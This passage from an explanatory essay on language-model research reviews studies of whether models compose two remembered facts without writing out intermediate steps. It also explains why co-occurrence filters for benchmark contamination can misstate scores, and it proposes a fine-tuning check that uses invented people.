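Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that feed the bridge back in as if it were a word in the question. When trained to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions correctly answered almost every question about the unpracticed world. But language models learn to predict every word, and when trained that way, the best version's average accuracy peaked at 78% and then fell to 49%. It still recalled both facts but was losing the ability to take the second step. Most earlier studies of this kind trained models only on the answers, so their results may not hold for ordinary language models.

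The table brings these results together. It covers standard models, without loops.

| Study | What the two-hop training examples left out | Two-hop result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Only the tested combination | 99.9% correct |
| Johnston and colleagues | Only the tested combination | Better than guessing |
| Johnston and colleagues | One fact in the position tested | No better than guessing |
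| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | The first fact | Improved late in training |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | The second fact | Near chance |
| Zhang and Chen | Every entity in the chain | At most 1.2% correct |
| Karmim and colleagues | Every person in the chain | 1–2% correct |

Exposure to combined facts can therefore lead a model to memorize the answers that the text states, and can also teach it to use the same facts in new combinations. In standard models, the second effect seems to reach only facts that the model has practiced combining, so it falls well short of a general skill.

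These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and their training text is much more repetitive. *Physics of Language Models* reports that even models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens of public text, had barely begun to show latent two-hop reasoning, although the prompt supplied the facts. Greenblatt's results with newer commercial models suggest that scale or better training can change this. The small models are more useful for showing what kinds of practice can matter than for predicting how well a large model will score.

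### The problem for filters

A co-occurrence filter tends to remove questions about the entities people write about most, and facts about those entities are more likely to appear in all kinds of combinations. The filter may therefore remove many of the questions that a model can answer by composing facts.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model never recalls a composed fact, and correctly composes 40% of chains whose second fact it has practiced combining and 5% of the others.

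| | Practiced second fact | Unpracticed second fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged questions | 400 | 100 | 165 of 500 (33%) |
| Clean questions | 100 | 400 | 60 of 500 (12%) |

Filtering lowers the score from 22.5% to 12% even though none of the answers came from memory, so memorized compositions explain none of the drop.

Matching questions by how often their entities appear in a corpus only partly solves this, because people may rarely combine even a common fact with others. The filter at least works on pairs, so a question that passes it can still have a second fact that is often combined with others in the training data. OLMo's success with the Philippine anthem may be an example, since its training data may well include other sentences that combine the anthem with facts about the country.

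If a builder can fine-tune the model, the mixed design offers a more direct check. For a flagged question about the Nobel laureate of the year in which a real actor was born, the builder would invent a person born in the same year, teach the model that birth year, and ask the same question about the invented person. The second fact is unchanged, so the model still benefits from any earlier training on it, but it can't have memorized an answer about someone who didn't exist. Teaching the model about many invented people at once, with different birth years, prevents it from succeeding by repeating one answer.

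If the model does about as well on the invented people as on the real ones, it probably didn't need memorized compositions to answer the flagged questions. A lower score on the invented people is harder to interpret, because Shi's results show that fine-tuning can store a fact in a form the model can repeat but can't easily use.
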